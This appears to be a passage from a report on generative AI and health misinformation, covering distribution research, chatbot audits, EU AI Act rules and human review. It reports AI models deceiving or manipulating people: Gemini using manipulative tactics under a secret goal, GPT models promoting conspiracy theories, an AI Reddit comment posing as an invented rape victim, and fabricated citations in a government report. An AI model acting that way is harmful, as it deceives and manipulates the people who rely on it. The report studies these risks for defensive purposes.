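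Few studies have measured behaviour directly. The statement cites research on 166 countries in which a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a two-point drop in the vaccination rate. Countries with more disinformation may differ in other ways, such as trust in government, so this does not show that disinformation caused the drop. Stronger evidence comes from Italy, where media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood immunisation.

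These findings are about misinformation in general, most of it written by people. They make it plausible that an AI-written falsehood could stop some people from getting vaccinated, but a single message probably has a small effect. A small effect could still matter if the message reached millions of people.

### The sceptics' case

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are "overblown". They think the spread of misinformation depends more on demand and distribution than on supply. Someone who wants to read that vaccines are dangerous can already find more articles than they have time to read, so another thousand would make little difference. Most other people never see such articles, or ignore them when they do.

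The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* reports doubts that better writing helps misinformation much, because polish can conflict with a producer's other goals, such as seeming authentic. An angry post with spelling mistakes may sound more like a real parent than a tidy paragraph does. LLMs can also write tailored misinformation, but they do little to improve the systems that deliver different messages to different people.

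Research on Facebook supports the emphasis on distribution. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated how much 13,206 widely viewed links about vaccines had reduced Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. For each link, they combined its audience with its predicted persuasiveness:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{number of views} \times \text{average effect per view}.$$

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged vaccine-sceptical content did, but few people saw them. According to MIT Sloan, the unflagged content reduced intentions 46 times as much in total. CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance much more than outright lies did* gives the example of a Chicago Tribune headline about a "healthy doctor" who died two weeks after vaccination. The headline was true,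 but it implied a link between the vaccine and the death that nobody had established. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, over six times the views of all the flagged content combined.

If 100,000 people like those in the tweet quiz saw one of GPT-3's false tweets, about 11,000 would believe it, compared with 8,000 for a typical false tweet written by a person. The human-written tweet would also convince about 11,000 people if 137,500 saw it. Someone spreading a falsehood could therefore match GPT-3's small advantage by finding an audience 38% larger.

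In a later paper, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that generative AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

This argument is strong for posts and articles but weaker for chatbots. People go to a chatbot with a question, so a false answer already has their attention and doesn't need to be distributed. Elections are also an imperfect guide to health fraud. A campaign has to sway many voters to change a result, but someone selling a fake cure can profit from a few hundred buyers among millions of viewers.

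### Harm that nobody intends

AI can also mislead people unintentionally. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports on an audit in *BMJ Open* of five popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, and 19.6% as highly problematic. The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and cancer, so the share of problematic answers would probably be lower for everyday questions. They tested the chatbots in February 2025, and much better models have come out since.

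Van der Linden and colleagues warn that false claims are likely to do more harm when trusted sources repeat them than when fringe ones do. In May 2025, a report on children's health from the US government's Make America Healthy Again Commission cited studies that do not exist. The news outlet NOTUS found seven of them, and The Washington Post found traces of ChatGPT in some of the links. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. Researchers looking for mistakes caught GPT-3's invented nasal vaccine before it reached the public, but these references were published.

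### Laws and international guidance

As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". That standard may be hard to apply to a false vaccine message, which might change the decision of one reader in a thousand. The risk would be small for each person but serious across a country.

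Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that AI produced it. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. The rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a health agency that properly checks its AI-written leaflets may not have to label them.

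AI labels probably do little to protect people from false claims, and fraudsters are unlikely to label their posts anyway. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed people a misleading ChatGPT article about economics. It influenced their reasoning about as much when the byline named ChatGPT as when it named a person. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect either.

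The World Health Organization's January 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which is not legally binding, recommends that governments require independent audits after companies release such models on a large scale. Audits like the one in *BMJ Open* can uncover errors, but they don't show that companies correct them afterwards. Menczer's similar recommendations range from voluntary transparency by platforms to regulation that assigns responsibility for harm.

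### What AI companies do

AI companies disagree about how to treat persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and said it would instead rely on rules on how people may use its models and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

DeepMind's research shows that this risk is hard to measure. Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies about public policy when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only a secret goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds. A company that counted manipulative replies would have thought the first version much more dangerous. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the United States on nearly every measure, so a test in one country may not show how a model will affect people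 elsewhere.

Better evidence supports making models stick to the truth. In the conspiracy experiments, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory, without detectably weakening its arguments against one. GPT-5.2 had no such instruction, but it usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three models in that experiment mostly followed their instructions, so in early 2026 this kind of protection depended on which company's model people used. It also doesn't protect people from models whose safeguards someone has removed.

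### Warnings, checks and human review

Teaching people to be wary of AI has had mixed results. Spearing and colleagues gave some readers an explanation of why AI-generated text can be biased or false. Those readers trusted AI less in general, but a misleading article influenced them about as much as it would have without the explanation. A later correction reduced the article's influence, but only the explanation and correction together eliminated it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning before a conversation helped people resist persuasion by a chatbot. A warning may work better when people know they are about to talk to the AI they are being warned about.

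Checking facts helps people who do it. In the experiment that Век describes, people who checked the assistant's claims found them much less credible, but only 61 of the 122 people given the choice did so. A fact-checking button that did not work made almost no difference, so offering a check did not in itself make people more careful.

Health agencies' main safeguard is to have a person review the text before it is published. Spitale and colleagues recommend that AI write health messages and trained people check them. In their study, even untrained readers judged real Twitter users' tweets more accurately than GPT-3 did. They correctly identified 72% of the true tweets and 92% of the false ones, compared with 64% and 89% for GPT-3. Current models are far better at this, so an agency might now use one to look for errors as well. But the untrained readers rejected 28% of the true tweets, which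 is a reason to use reviewers who know the subject.

What reviewers catch also depends on what they are looking for. The Zurich team says that a researcher read every AI comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, yet the comment from an invented rape victim was still posted on Reddit. An agency's reviewers might check every fact in a leaflet and still miss a misleading emphasis or a made-up patient story. The agency could estimate how much they miss by planting known errors in AI drafts and counting how many get through.
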